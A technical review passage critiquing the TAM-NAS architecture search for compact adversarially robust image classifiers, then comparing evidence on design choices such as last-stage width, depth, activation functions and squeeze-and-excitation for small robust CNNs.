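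Training-free scores may partly measure network size. Selecting by R-Score tends to favor convolutions over pooling layers, which gives the network more weights. In NAS-RobBench-201, where every network has the same width and number of cells, a cell with more convolutions has more capacity and will often be more robust for that reason. Counting parameters takes almost no computation, so a score should predict robustness better than the parameter count does before anyone relies on it. Because width and depth are fixed, the benchmark also cannot test whether an estimate can compare a narrow, deep network with a wide, shallow one, a choice that anyone designing for a two-million-parameter limit has to make.

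## TAM-NAS, a search among networks of about two million parameters

TAM-NAS is an architecture search among networks of roughly two million parameters. It tries to reduce clean error, adversarial error and parameter count together. A preprint, *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021), introduced the method, and Xie, Wang and colleagues published the final version in 2023 as *Tiny adversarial multi-objective one-shot neural architecture search*. The focus on tiny networks is an advantage for phones, though Liu, Cheng and Jin see it as a limitation.

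The best TAM-NAS network has 2.15 million parameters and 80.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is good for an adversarially trained network of that size. Its accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 is only 35.0%, while other groups have trained MobileNetV2, which is nearly the same size, to 48% or more. The training settings probably explain much of that difference, so the results are weak evidence of how robust the architecture could be.

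### The supernet and its 22 blocks

The supernet follows ShuffleNetV2 and has 16 positions, each holding one block. The first four positions produce 48 channels on a 16×16 grid, the next eight 96 channels on an 8×8 grid, and the last four 192 channels on a 4×4 grid.

Xie and colleagues designed 22 blocks of three types:

- Six tiny blocks. Each is a ShuffleNetV2 unit or a variant modelled on Xception, another design that uses depthwise separable convolutions. The depthwise filters are 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and a squeeze-and-excitation layer follows them.
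- Twelve tiny robust blocks, which are the same six with one of two kinds of non-local layer added.
- Four pure robust blocks, which consist of a non-local layer and a squeeze-and-excitation layer without the ShuffleNet convolutions.

A squeeze-and-excitation layer averages each channel over the grid, uses the averages to compute a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel, and scales each channel by its multiplier. Because the multiplier applies to the whole channel, the layer cannot scale one part of the picture differently from another.

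A non-local layer compares every point on the grid with every other point. Let xᵢ be the list of channel values at point i. Leaving out some learned weights, the simpler kind computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · xₖ)

and adds yᵢ to xᵢ. Each point therefore receives a weighted average of the whole grid, in which similar points count most. The other kind multiplies the lists by learned weights before comparing them.

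The idea comes from image denoising, where averaging similar parts of a picture reduces random noise. If 16 similar points have independent noise of equal size, their average has a quarter as much. But an attacker who knows the network can choose a perturbation that pushes all 16 points in the same direction, and the average then moves as far as the points do. The analogy with denoising is therefore a weak reason to expect robustness against PGD.

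Each block also has a channel ratio, from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. It multiplies the number of channels inside the block but doesn't change the number at the block's input or output, so neighbouring blocks still fit together. For example, the three convolutions in a ShuffleNetV2 unit with 96 channels have 5,040 weights at a ratio of 1.0, about 1,000 at 0.2 and about 10,100 at 2.0. With a choice of 22 blocks and ten ratios at each of 16 positions, the search space contains up to 220¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁷, networks.

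However, much of each network lies outside these blocks. According to the published list of layers, the network averages each channel over the grid after the last block, and a 1×1 convolution then turns 920 channels into 1,024. That convolution has 942,080 weights, more than half of a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the search cannot change it. The list is not fully consistent, because an earlier layer has only 176 channels, but the blocks hold far too few weights to reach 1.7 million without a large layer somewhere else. The convolution runs only once per picture, so it adds little arithmetic, but it does not help the earlier layers filter out a perturbation.

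### Training the supernet in two phases

Xie and colleagues trained the supernet for 1,000 epochs. The program varied only the blocks for the first 500 epochs, then varied blocks and channel ratios together, because the supernet had trouble converging when both varied from the start. Only the ratios 1.8 and 2.0 were available at first, and the program added the next smaller ratio every 20 epochs. It accepted only candidates with 1.82 to 2.38 million parameters in the first phase and 1.61 to 2.37 million in the second.

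TAM-NAS trained its supernet with TRADES, the loss that weighs clean accuracy against robustness, with a weight of 1 on the robustness term. YOPO made training faster by taking most attack steps in the first layer alone. An epoch took 2.5 minutes on one V100 graphics card, so training the whole supernet took about 42 hours.

The main weakness of this schedule is that the program picked a new candidate only once every 20 epochs, while many supernet methods pick one for every batch. At that rate, 1,000 epochs cover just 50 candidates. If every block was equally likely, the chance that a particular block never appeared at a particular position was

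(21/22)⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

and its weights there would still have been random when the search began. The narrowest ratio would have become available only around epoch 680, after the learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its starting value. Narrow blocks therefore had less chance to adapt than wide ones.

### Scoring with borrowed weights

NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates by Pareto dominance, then searched for 20 generations. It kept 50 networks and created 50 children in each generation, so it scored roughly 1,000 networks. To score a network, it copied the network's weights from the supernet, measured accuracy on clean images and under PGD, and looked up the parameter count in a table prepared in advance.

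Hypervolume, the usual measure of a front's quality, stopped rising around generation 18. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign of convergence, but it could also mean that the population had lost its variety. They chose each parent as the best of ten randomly drawn networks, whereas NSGA-II normally uses the best of two. With a population of 50, a draw of ten includes at least one of the top five networks 69% of the time, compared with 19% for a draw of two. Larger draws speed up the search but make the children more alike.

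Xie and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the training images. This would reward memorization in a large network, but it matters less here because a compact network usually can't fit its training images very closely under adversarial training. A separate validation set would still have been safer.

### Retraining and the changed order

After the search, Xie and colleagues gave each network on the front new random weights and trained it for 100 epochs. They compared this with fine-tuning, which used the same settings but started from the supernet's weights. The table shows the average gain from training from scratch over fine-tuning, in percentage points, with the range across networks in brackets.

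| Supernet training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255, 10 attack steps | 11.5 (6.9 to 15.3) | 8.4 (2.0 to 12.6) |
| ε = 4/255, 10 attack steps | 9.6 (4.6 to 18.1) | 5.4 (1.8 to 8.9) |
| ε = 8/255, 2 attack steps | 17.1 (9.8 to 25.9) | 9.0 (0.3 to 16.3) |

Training from scratch worked better in every case. This is surprising because, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, the supernet's weights should have been at least as good a starting point as random ones. Units that died during supernet training might explain the result, since a dead layer cannot recover, but Xie and colleagues didn't test this. They attribute the result to the 20 epochs of training, which they say are too few to give a new candidate good weights. They suggest using the supernet to find the best architecture, not to supply its weights.

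But the search chose the architectures by testing them with those same weights. If the weights are too poor to train from, the scores based on them are also doubtful. The order of the networks on the front changed greatly after retraining, which also suggests that the scores were unreliable. Xie and colleagues present the change as good news because many small networks improved a lot, but this applies only to networks that reached the front. Retraining can't help a good architecture that scored badly with borrowed weights and was dropped in an early generation.

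It is hard to judge how unreliable the scores were without a rank correlation between the errors before and after retraining. Retraining some random architectures of the same size would also have been useful. If the random networks did about as well as the ones the search found, the search contributed little beyond its choice of blocks and size range.

### How the supernet's attack changed the results

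Xie and colleagues repeated the search with supernets trained against different attacks. For each front, the table below gives the network with the best accuracy under attack after retraining. The tests used 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Supernet ε | Attack steps | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD at ε = 2/255 | PGD at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10 | 1.66 | 82.0% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
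| 4/255 | 10 | 1.68 | 75.8% | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| 6/255 | 10 | 1.68 | 78.6% | 67.8% | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 10 | 1.75 | 73.2% | 62.6% | 31.0% |
| 8/255 | 2 | 1.68 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 31.8% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 1.76 | 73.2% | 62.5% | 29.4% |
| 8/255, double width | 1 | 2.19 | 79.9% | 69.4% | 31.7% |

Accuracy at 8/255 rises from 8.8% to 31.0% as the supernet's training budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to the supernet, which they say cannot produce resilient subnets if it is trained on weak perturbations. But retraining discards the supernet's weights, so the supernet can affect the final result only through the choice of architecture. A 22-point difference would be very large for architectures from the same search space that differ in size by only 5%.

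A simpler explanation is that Xie and colleagues retrained each network with the same budget (ε) as its supernet. Their list of retraining settings does not include ε. A network trained at 2/255 should do well on clean images and badly at 8/255, as in the first row. If they did retrain this way, the first four rows mostly show the effect of ordinary adversarial training at different budgets.

The number of attack steps made less difference. Two steps gave slightly higher robust accuracy than ten, and clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a supernet trained with five steps led to a network with 90.5% clean and 54.7% PGD accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 50.9% for ten steps. Training a supernet with fewer steps therefore seems a reasonable way to save time. These results don't establish that fewer steps improve the networks, because accuracy varies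 by several points from one search to another. For example, the 4/255 network had lower clean accuracy than the 6/255 network, although a smaller budget normally reduces clean accuracy less.

Doubling the supernet's width improved clean accuracy more clearly, by 6.7 points over the single-width supernet that also trained with one attack step. Robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Supernets four and eight times as wide failed to converge. The doubled supernet led to a network with only 24% more parameters, which Xie and colleagues took as proof that their search is efficient. A simpler possible explanation is that the large final convolution stayed the same size, in which case the rest of the network grew by about half.

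### The Lego-Net and its design rule

To find out what good compact networks have in common, Xie and colleagues took the ten best subnets and counted which blocks and ratios appeared at each position. Their design rule has two parts:

- Put robust or tiny robust blocks early and tiny blocks late. The top networks mostly had blocks with non-local layers in the first four positions and tiny blocks in the last eight.
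- Make the early blocks wide inside and the late blocks narrow. The top networks used large channel ratios in the first three positions and the smallest ones in the last three.

They tested the rule by building a network, Lego-Net, from the most common block and ratio at each position. Both networks in the table come from the CIFAR-10 search with the double-width supernet.

| Network | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255 | 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255 |
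|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best searched subnet | 2.19 | 79.9% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| Lego-Net | 2.15 | 80.5% | 35.0% | 34.4% |

On SVHN, a Lego-Net raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 92.8% and PGD accuracy from 57.4% to 61.9%, again with slightly fewer parameters. These gains are larger than the sampling error from the test images, but each comes from a single training run.

Lego-Net uses the same blocks and ratios as the searched subnet and beats it on all three objectives. This improvement supports the rule, but it also shows that the search missed a better network. Either the search never tried Lego-Net's combination or it scored poorly with the borrowed weights. Combining the most common choices may have averaged out some of the errors in individual scores.

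The evidence for wide early and narrow late channels is more consistent than the evidence for the order of the blocks. All ten networks used the smallest ratio in the last position, and six used 1.8 in the first. The most common block at each position appeared in only two to six networks, and at the fourth position no block appeared in more than two. The ten networks may also share ancestors, so they may not be independent evidence.

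The rule about early robust blocks is also in some doubt because it depends on knowing which blocks are which, and Xie and colleagues' descriptions of the blocks contradict each other. They say that blocks 12 to 21 contain a non-local layer, but their table of components implies that 16 of the 22 blocks do. They also appear to exclude non-local layers from positions that halve the grid, yet the most common block at the first position, which halves the grid, is number 15.

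Xie and colleagues explain both parts of the rule by arguing that PGD changes individual pixels, so strong early layers can reduce its effect before it spreads. This is plausible, but the objective of reducing parameter count would favour narrow late blocks even if robustness played no part. In a plain ShuffleNetV2 unit, reducing the ratio from 1.0 to 0.2 saves about 1,100 weights in an early block with 48 channels and about 15,400, or 14 times as many, in a late block with 192 channels.

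Each weight in the early block is used at 256 grid points, compared with 16 in the late one, so narrowing the two blocks saves similar amounts of arithmetic, about 280,000 and 250,000 MACs respectively. Early non-local layers also need much more computation than late ones. On a 16×16 grid such a layer compares 65,536 pairs of points, but only 256 on a 4×4 grid. This difference barely affects the parameter count, so a network that follows the rule may be slower on a phone than its size suggests.

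An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the parameter count fixed and reversing the order, with tiny blocks early and robust blocks late. Another could keep the same blocks and make every ratio equal. Lego-Net works better than one searched subnet, but without such comparisons we can't tell which part of the rule is responsible.

### Percentages and the claim about size

The gains Xie and colleagues report often look larger than they are because they are relative. An increase from 20% to 22% accuracy, for example, is a relative gain of 10% but only two percentage points. Some of their figures also come from attacks with a budget of 2/255, where the differences were larger. The table converts three of their claims about adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 to percentage points.

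| Comparison | Stated gain | Points at ε = 2/255 | Points at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attack steps instead of ten | 6.4% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Double-width supernet | 10.9% | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Lego-Net instead of best searched subnet | 10.36% | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The paper also reports that Lego-Net is 104.7% smaller than RobNet-small, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%. RobNet-small has 4.41 million parameters, 104.7% more than Lego-Net's 2.15 million, so the reduction is about 51%.

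More importantly, Xie and colleagues claim that a subnet's performance depends strongly on how its supernet was trained but not on the subnet's own size, and they contrast this with the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their evidence is that a network with 1.68 million parameters did better than one with 1.75 million. These two networks differ in size by about 4%, whereas those of Mądry and colleagues differed by a factor of about a hundred. Xie and colleagues' two networks also differ in architecture and in the attack used to train the supernet, and either could easily outweigh such a small difference in size.

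The matching comparison on SVHN mistakenly repeats the CIFAR-10 result in its baseline row, so it compares accuracies on two different datasets. With the correct baseline, the smaller network is still better, but the sizes again differ by only about 5%. The double-width experiment, in which size varied most, suggests the opposite, because the larger network improved on both accuracies. However, that comparison also changed the architecture.

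### Why is the robust accuracy so low?

The main outside comparison is RobNet-small, from the search by Guo and colleagues. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) reports that it has 78.05% clean accuracy and 48.32% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Lego-Net is half the size and 2.5 points more accurate on clean images, but 13.3 points less accurate under the attack.

Xie and colleagues respond that most real attackers would probably use perturbations smaller than 8/255. At 2/255, Lego-Net keeps 70.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 9.8 points below its clean accuracy. This would be a good argument if Lego-Net did better than RobNet-small at 2/255, but there is no RobNet figure for that budget. Xie and colleagues also offer no evidence about the attacks phones actually face.

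RobNet-small is twice as large as Lego-Net, so size could explain some of the gap. MobileNetV2 is closer to Lego-Net in size. In the table below, the MobileNetV2 results come from two groups mentioned earlier, and the MobileNetV3 result comes from the TAM-NAS preprint.

| Network | Million parameters | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego-Net | 2.15 | TRADES with YOPO, weight 1 | 80.5% | 35.0% |
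| MobileNetV2, Liu, Cheng and Jin | 2.30 | PGD training | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| MobileNetV2, Li and colleagues | just over 2 | TRADES | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| MobileNetV3, TAM-NAS preprint | 4.93 | not stated | 76.1% | 26.7% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 7-step PGD training | 78.1% | 48.3% |

MobileNetV2 was not designed for robustness, but when trained with TRADES it is slightly more accurate than Lego-Net on clean images and 15 points more accurate under attack, with about the same number of parameters. The two networks' training settings differ, so this is not strong evidence against the searched architecture.

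The two MobileNetV3 results in this report suggest that the settings can matter a lot. The preprint reports 26.7% under PGD, while a somewhat smaller version trained with TRADES reached 48.6% in the ProARD experiments, a gap of about 22 points between similar architectures. Lego-Net's eight-point lead over MobileNetV3 in the preprint may therefore show only that it performs better under weak training.

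Other baselines in the final paper are just as surprising, and beating them is not much of an achievement. A ResNet-18 with 3.42 million parameters has only 60.8% clean accuracy and 28.0% PGD accuracy, whereas Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had trained one with 2.8 million weights to 81.4% clean accuracy and 42.7% under a stronger attack. The table also lists nearly the same accuracy for the larger ResNet-18 at 2/255 as at 8/255, which is hard to believe. The 2021 search by Liu and Jin (listed as MORNAS) is given 60.0% clean accuracy, although they reported 84.1% for their best network.

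One likely cause of Lego-Net's low robust accuracy is the TRADES weight of 1, which favours clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by 5.9 points and clean accuracy fell by 5.3. If Lego-Net's accuracies changed by the same amounts, they would be about 75% clean and 41% robust, still worse than either MobileNetV2 on both measures. So the weight probably explains less than half of the gap. It might explain even less, since a small digit classifier got worse on both measures when Yang and colleagues raised the weight.

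The weight also doesn't explain why Lego-Net's clean accuracy isn't higher. At a weight of 1, the ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues had 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy, a gap of 42 points. Lego-Net's gap is similar, at 45 points, but both of its accuracies are much lower. Its smaller capacity may be part of the reason, because the ResNet-18 has about five times as many parameters. YOPO is a less likely cause, since it slightly improved both accuracies when its inventors combined it with TRADES on a ResNet-18.

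Two other features of TAM-NAS could have reduced both accuracies. The first is weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero to reduce overfitting but can make a small network underfit if it is too strong. Xie and colleagues give its value for retraining as 0.005, ten times the value for the supernet. The second is the final convolution. If Lego-Net kept it, 44% of the network's parameters are used only after the image has been reduced to a single list of channel values, so the network may have less useful capacity than its parameter count suggests.

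One could measure how much of the gap comes from the architecture by training Lego-Net and MobileNetV2 with identical settings and the usual weight decay, once at a TRADES weight of 1 and once at 6. Each of these four runs would take about four hours on one graphics card at the speed Xie and colleagues report, far less time than training the supernet.

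## Design features that help or hurt at small size

TAM-NAS favoured wide early blocks and narrow late ones, but the study did not compare this with the reverse order at the same size. Better-controlled experiments on other networks also found that the last part of a network needs fewer weights than designers usually give it. This is the only design rule in this section with direct support below five million parameters. The others come from larger networks, and some conflict.

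Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *RobArch* that studies of architecture rarely hold the number of parameters fixed, so a design may be more robust only because it is bigger.

### Fewer weights in the last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from a WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks. The last stage has 640 channels on an 8×8 grid. It holds about 76% of the network's 46 million weights but does a third of the arithmetic, as calculated from the layer widths.

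One study gave each of a network's three stages one, three, five, seven or nine blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by about six points, so robustness depends a lot on where the weights are. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

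Narrowing the last stage worked equally well and saved more weights. Reducing it from 640 to 256 channels raised PGD accuracy from about 52% to at least 54% and left 17 million parameters, though it reduced computation by only 28%. Going down to 128 channels hurt robustness, and removing the stage left the network two points worse than the original. Similar cuts in the first two stages mostly lowered robustness.

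Huang and colleagues (2021) explain this through the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the network's output. For a fully connected network with independent, normally distributed weights, they prove that its expected value is at most

Π (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ, multiplied over the layers j

where hⱼ is the number of units in layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers raise this limit if σⱼ stays the same. But networks usually start training with σⱼ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the effect of width, so the formula is weak evidence. The measurements are more convincing. Narrowing the last stage made the whole network's output less sensitive to attack, while narrowing the first stage only steadied the output of that stage.

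They also tested the rule on compact networks. The first three rows below show the WRN-34 with the narrow last stage and every width scaled by the same factor. The last two compare a DARTS network before and after narrowing its last stage.

| Network | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34, quarter width | 1.07 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| WRN-34, half width | 4.27 | 84.3% | 54.1% |
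| WRN-34, full width | 17.05 | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| DARTS, original | 6.58 | 86.6% | 54.2% |
| DARTS, narrow last stage | 2.53 | 85.8% | 55.0% |

The two DARTS networks provide the most direct test at small size. The narrower one has 62% fewer weights, yet it lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and was slightly more robust. Under GAMA, a stronger 100-step attack, the two were nearly equal, at 50.7% and 50.9%. These results come from each network's best epoch under PGD. At the last epoch, the narrower network led by 2.9 points, so it probably overfitted less. Its AutoAttack figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to a DenseNet's in the same table.

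The quarter-width WRN-34 has no baseline with ordinary widths, but it compares well with the MobileNetV2 of Liu, Cheng and Jin, which is about twice as large but less accurate by 3.6 points on clean images and 2.9 points under PGD. However, the WRN-34 needs about 305 million MACs, which is 1.7 to 3.4 times as much arithmetic as MobileNetV2, depending on how Liu, Cheng and Jin counted FLOPs. A WRN-34 with the usual proportions and the same number of parameters would need about half as many MACs as the quarter-width one. The rule therefore suits a device with little storage better than one with a slow processor.

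### Deep and narrow networks

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), a different group, Huang, Lu and colleagues, adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, mostly with TRADES. They tried 343 ways of dividing depth among three stages and 512 ways of dividing width. The best networks again had a small last stage. On average, their depths were in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, and their widening factors, which multiply a standard width for each stage, were in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.

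They then held the arithmetic fixed and exchanged width for depth, measuring the balance by

r = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣW)

where D is the number of blocks in a stage and W its widening factor. Robustness peaked at about r = 0.7 and fell quickly beyond it. A standard WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a factor of 10 in each stage, so r = 12/42 = 0.29. Their design for the same amount of arithmetic has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with factors of 5, 7 and 3, which gives 35/50 = 0.7.

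Combined with a new residual block, this design reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with 19.2 million parameters. The WRN-28-10 reached 84.6% and 51.7% with 36.5 million, and an AdvRush network enlarged to 32.6 million reached 52.9% under AutoAttack. These figures are averages over three runs, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same study shows that the earlier rule can roughly double the computation. With about 67 million parameters, a WRN-34 with a narrow last stage needs 19.1 billion FLOPs, compared with 9.6 billion for one with the usual proportions. Huang and colleagues (2021) had found that the narrower last stage improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points after PGD training and 1.6 points after TRADES. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

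Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, also found that deep, narrow networks did better on ImageNet. They divided each stage's channel count by its number of blocks and averaged the results over all stages except the last. The best averages were between 7.5 and 13.5, and ResNet-50's is 32. Adjusting ResNet-50's depth and width to fit this range, while keeping its size nearly the same, raised its accuracy under 10-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9%.

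A WRN-34-10 has a width-to-depth ratio of 48, but the quarter-width version above has 40/5 = 8 in the first stage and 80/5 = 16 in the second, an average of 12. Shrinking the widths has already brought the network into the recommended range, so it doesn't necessarily need to be deeper as well. Peng and colleagues also found that training became unstable as the ratio approached zero. Dead layers may be part of the reason, although residual connections can carry information past them. Huang and colleagues (2022) tested their scaling rules only down to about five million parameters, so the best depth for a network of one or two million is still uncertain.

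### The kink in ReLU

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so the gradients that PGD follows can be misleading. If a unit's input is −0.01, for example, the gradient doesn't reflect that a slight increase would switch the unit on. When thousands of units have inputs near zero, the gradient can change a lot within a single attack step.

A smooth function gives the attack some warning. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, used a version of softplus:

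f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1/(1 + exp(−αx))

With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01. At −0.5 it is only 0.007, so the function still behaves like ReLU away from zero.

To test the explanation, several versions of a ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack. All of them used ReLU to compute their outputs, but some used the slope of a smooth approximation to ReLU when computing gradients.

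| Gradients with the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | 200-step PGD at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| For the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| For updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients for the attack produced harder training images, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Better weight updates helped more, raising both robust and clean accuracy. Replacing ReLU completely with SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), raised robust accuracy to 42.3% and clean accuracy to 69.7%.

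SiLU also differs from ReLU in responding to negative inputs, so Xie, Tan and colleagues tried a smooth function that outputs zero for every negative input. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy, which suggests that smoothness accounts for most of the gain. Conversely, adding a kink to ELU, another smooth function, lowered robust accuracy by up to 7.9 points.

The results for smaller networks are much less clear. EfficientNet-B0, a phone-sized network with about five million parameters, reached 65.1% clean and 37.6% robust accuracy with SiLU, but there is no ReLU version for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack with softplus and 0.7 with GELU, another smooth function. SiLU made the ResNet-18 significantly worse, and its training error was 4.1 points higher than with ReLU, so the network was underfitting.

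Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the training settings. ReLU did better in most cases under their ordinary 100-epoch training, while SiLU did better with 400 epochs and averaged weights. Smooth functions also needed weight decay turned off for the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization, which standardizes each channel before the activation function. This is probably because weight decay shrinks these parameters and pushes the activation function's inputs towards zero. Near zero, SiLU is almost a straight line, x/2, so the layer loses some of its ability to represent complex functions. ReLU avoids this problem because its kink is at zero, so it stays nonlinear however small the inputs are.

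A compact network has little capacity to spare, so choosing SiLU because it worked on ImageNet is risky. Softplus and GELU look safer based on the ResNet-18 results, though ResNet-18 is much larger than a compact network. Smooth functions with a non-zero slope for negative inputs might also stop units from dying, which would matter most in narrow networks, but none of these experiments tests that.

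### Squeeze-and-excitation and early downsampling

The evidence on squeeze-and-excitation is contradictory. Huang and colleagues (2022) added it to a residual network with 265 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.9% under PGD and from 85.5% to 84.6% on clean images. When they also added a skip connection around each squeeze-and-excitation layer, accuracy under PGD was 0.4 points higher than in the original network.

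Peng and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from the reduction ratio r. The layer condenses its c channel averages into c/r numbers, then expands these into c multipliers, so a larger r means fewer weights. In a WRN-22-10 with 27 million parameters, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.4% without the layer, 49.1% with r between 2 and 8, and 47.4% with r = 64. The ratio does not fully explain the conflict, because the other group used r = 16, and at that value the layer still improved the WRN-22-10 by half a point. The two groups also used different networks and training losses.

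Small values of r add substantially to the size of a compact network. The layer needs about 2c²/r weights, or 4,608 for 96 channels and r = 4. This increases the number of weights in a standard 3×3 convolution by 6%, but in a depthwise separable one by 46%. A fair test at a fixed size would have to remove as many weights elsewhere, and neither group did this for a compact network.

Downsampling, which shrinks the grid, also affects robustness. ResNet-50 normally halves the grid twice before its first residual block. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, moving the second halving into that block raised accuracy under PGD from 30.6% to 33.1%. Widening the first layer from 64 to 96 channels added 1.5 points and only about 10,000 weights. Both results suggest that more computation near the input helps, which again adds more to a phone's arithmetic than to its storage.

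Tests by Huang and colleagues (2022) gave less reason to change two other design choices, normalization and filter size. Batch normalization ranked best overall, and instance normalization, which standardizes each picture separately, was two points worse under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. For small pictures, 3×3 filters seem sufficient. Huang and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of filters 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide in three stages, and larger filters generally did not help until the pictures were enlarged to 128×128 pixels, where robustness was lower anyway.

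Peng and colleagues combined their rules for depth, width, downsampling, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.2 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the rules added 3.5 points to a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD but only 0.3 to one trained with TRADES. A design's benefit can therefore nearly disappear under a different training loss, even in a large network.

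### Depthwise convolutions and small transformers

Peng and colleagues also trained several small ImageNet networks with the same fast, one-step method. The table shows their accuracy under 10-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Million parameters | Depthwise convolutions | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1 | No | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | Yes | 41.6% | 21.9% |
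| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | Yes | 48.8% | 26.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 2.0× | 7 | Yes | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | No | 46.6% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | No | 56.1% | 30.4% |

Networks with depthwise convolutions can be robust, since EfficientNet-B0 was more robust than a ResNet-18 more than twice its size. But EfficientNet-B0 also has squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, both of which helped larger networks on ImageNet. MobileNetV2, with a third of the ResNet-18's parameters, was 2.7 points less robust, which looks reasonable for its size.

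The two failures probably had more to do with the training than with the designs. SqueezeNet's 0.1% accuracy is what random guessing among a thousand classes would give. ShuffleNetV2 classified half of the clean images correctly and almost none of the attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in networks trained on FGSM images. TAM-NAS also used ShuffleNet blocks, but its networks became somewhat robust.

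Results on grouped convolutions offer some indirect evidence. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and convolves each separately, and a depthwise convolution is the extreme case with one channel per group. Huang and colleagues (2022) found that using four groups left PGD accuracy unchanged at 57.5% in a large network with bottleneck blocks, which narrow the channels before a 3×3 convolution and widen them afterwards. Grouping hurt robustness in basic blocks, which have two 3×3 convolutions. The inverted bottleneck, which MobileNetV2 uses, did not outperform both other block types at any size they tested. However, even the small models in that comparison had tens of millions of parameters.

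None of these experiments compares standard and depthwise convolutions in otherwise identical networks with the same parameter count. The quarter-width WRN-34, which uses standard convolutions, did well with barely a million parameters, so the comparison seems worth making. Depthwise convolutions might still do better if the limit were on arithmetic operations instead of parameters.

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and repeatedly compare all the patches with one another. The smallest one in Peng and colleagues' comparison is DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, about ten times as many as a MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10. Its published CIFAR-10 results are 83.0% clean accuracy and 48.3% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters reached 84.1% and 50.0% after PGD training, but the two models' training methods differ.

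That difference can matter a lot. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, had only 21.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet with the fast one-step method. With training designed for it, ConvNeXt-T reached 67.6% clean accuracy and 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ranking compact transformers and convolutional networks under one shared set of training settings could therefore be badly misleading. These comparisons include no compact transformers.

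### How the rules compare with the searches

| Design choice | Results from larger networks | Evidence below five million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Less capacity late, more early | Both Huang studies and Peng and colleagues agree | DARTS pair, ARNAS widths, TAM-NAS's best networks |
| Deep and narrow | Huang and colleagues (2022) and Peng and colleagues agree | No controlled comparison |
| Smooth activation | Large gains on ImageNet, mixed on CIFAR-10 | No comparison with ReLU |
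| Squeeze-and-excitation | Contradictory | No controlled comparison |
| Later downsampling | Helps on ImageNet | No controlled comparison |

The studies' agreement on capacity is more convincing because their methods differ. Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked their 125 networks by robustness alone, so a small last stage cannot have ranked well just because it saved parameters, as it might have in TAM-NAS. In ARNAS, moving channels towards the input produced most of the improvement. Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, likewise concluded that accurate, robust networks tend to need very different structures near the input and near the output.

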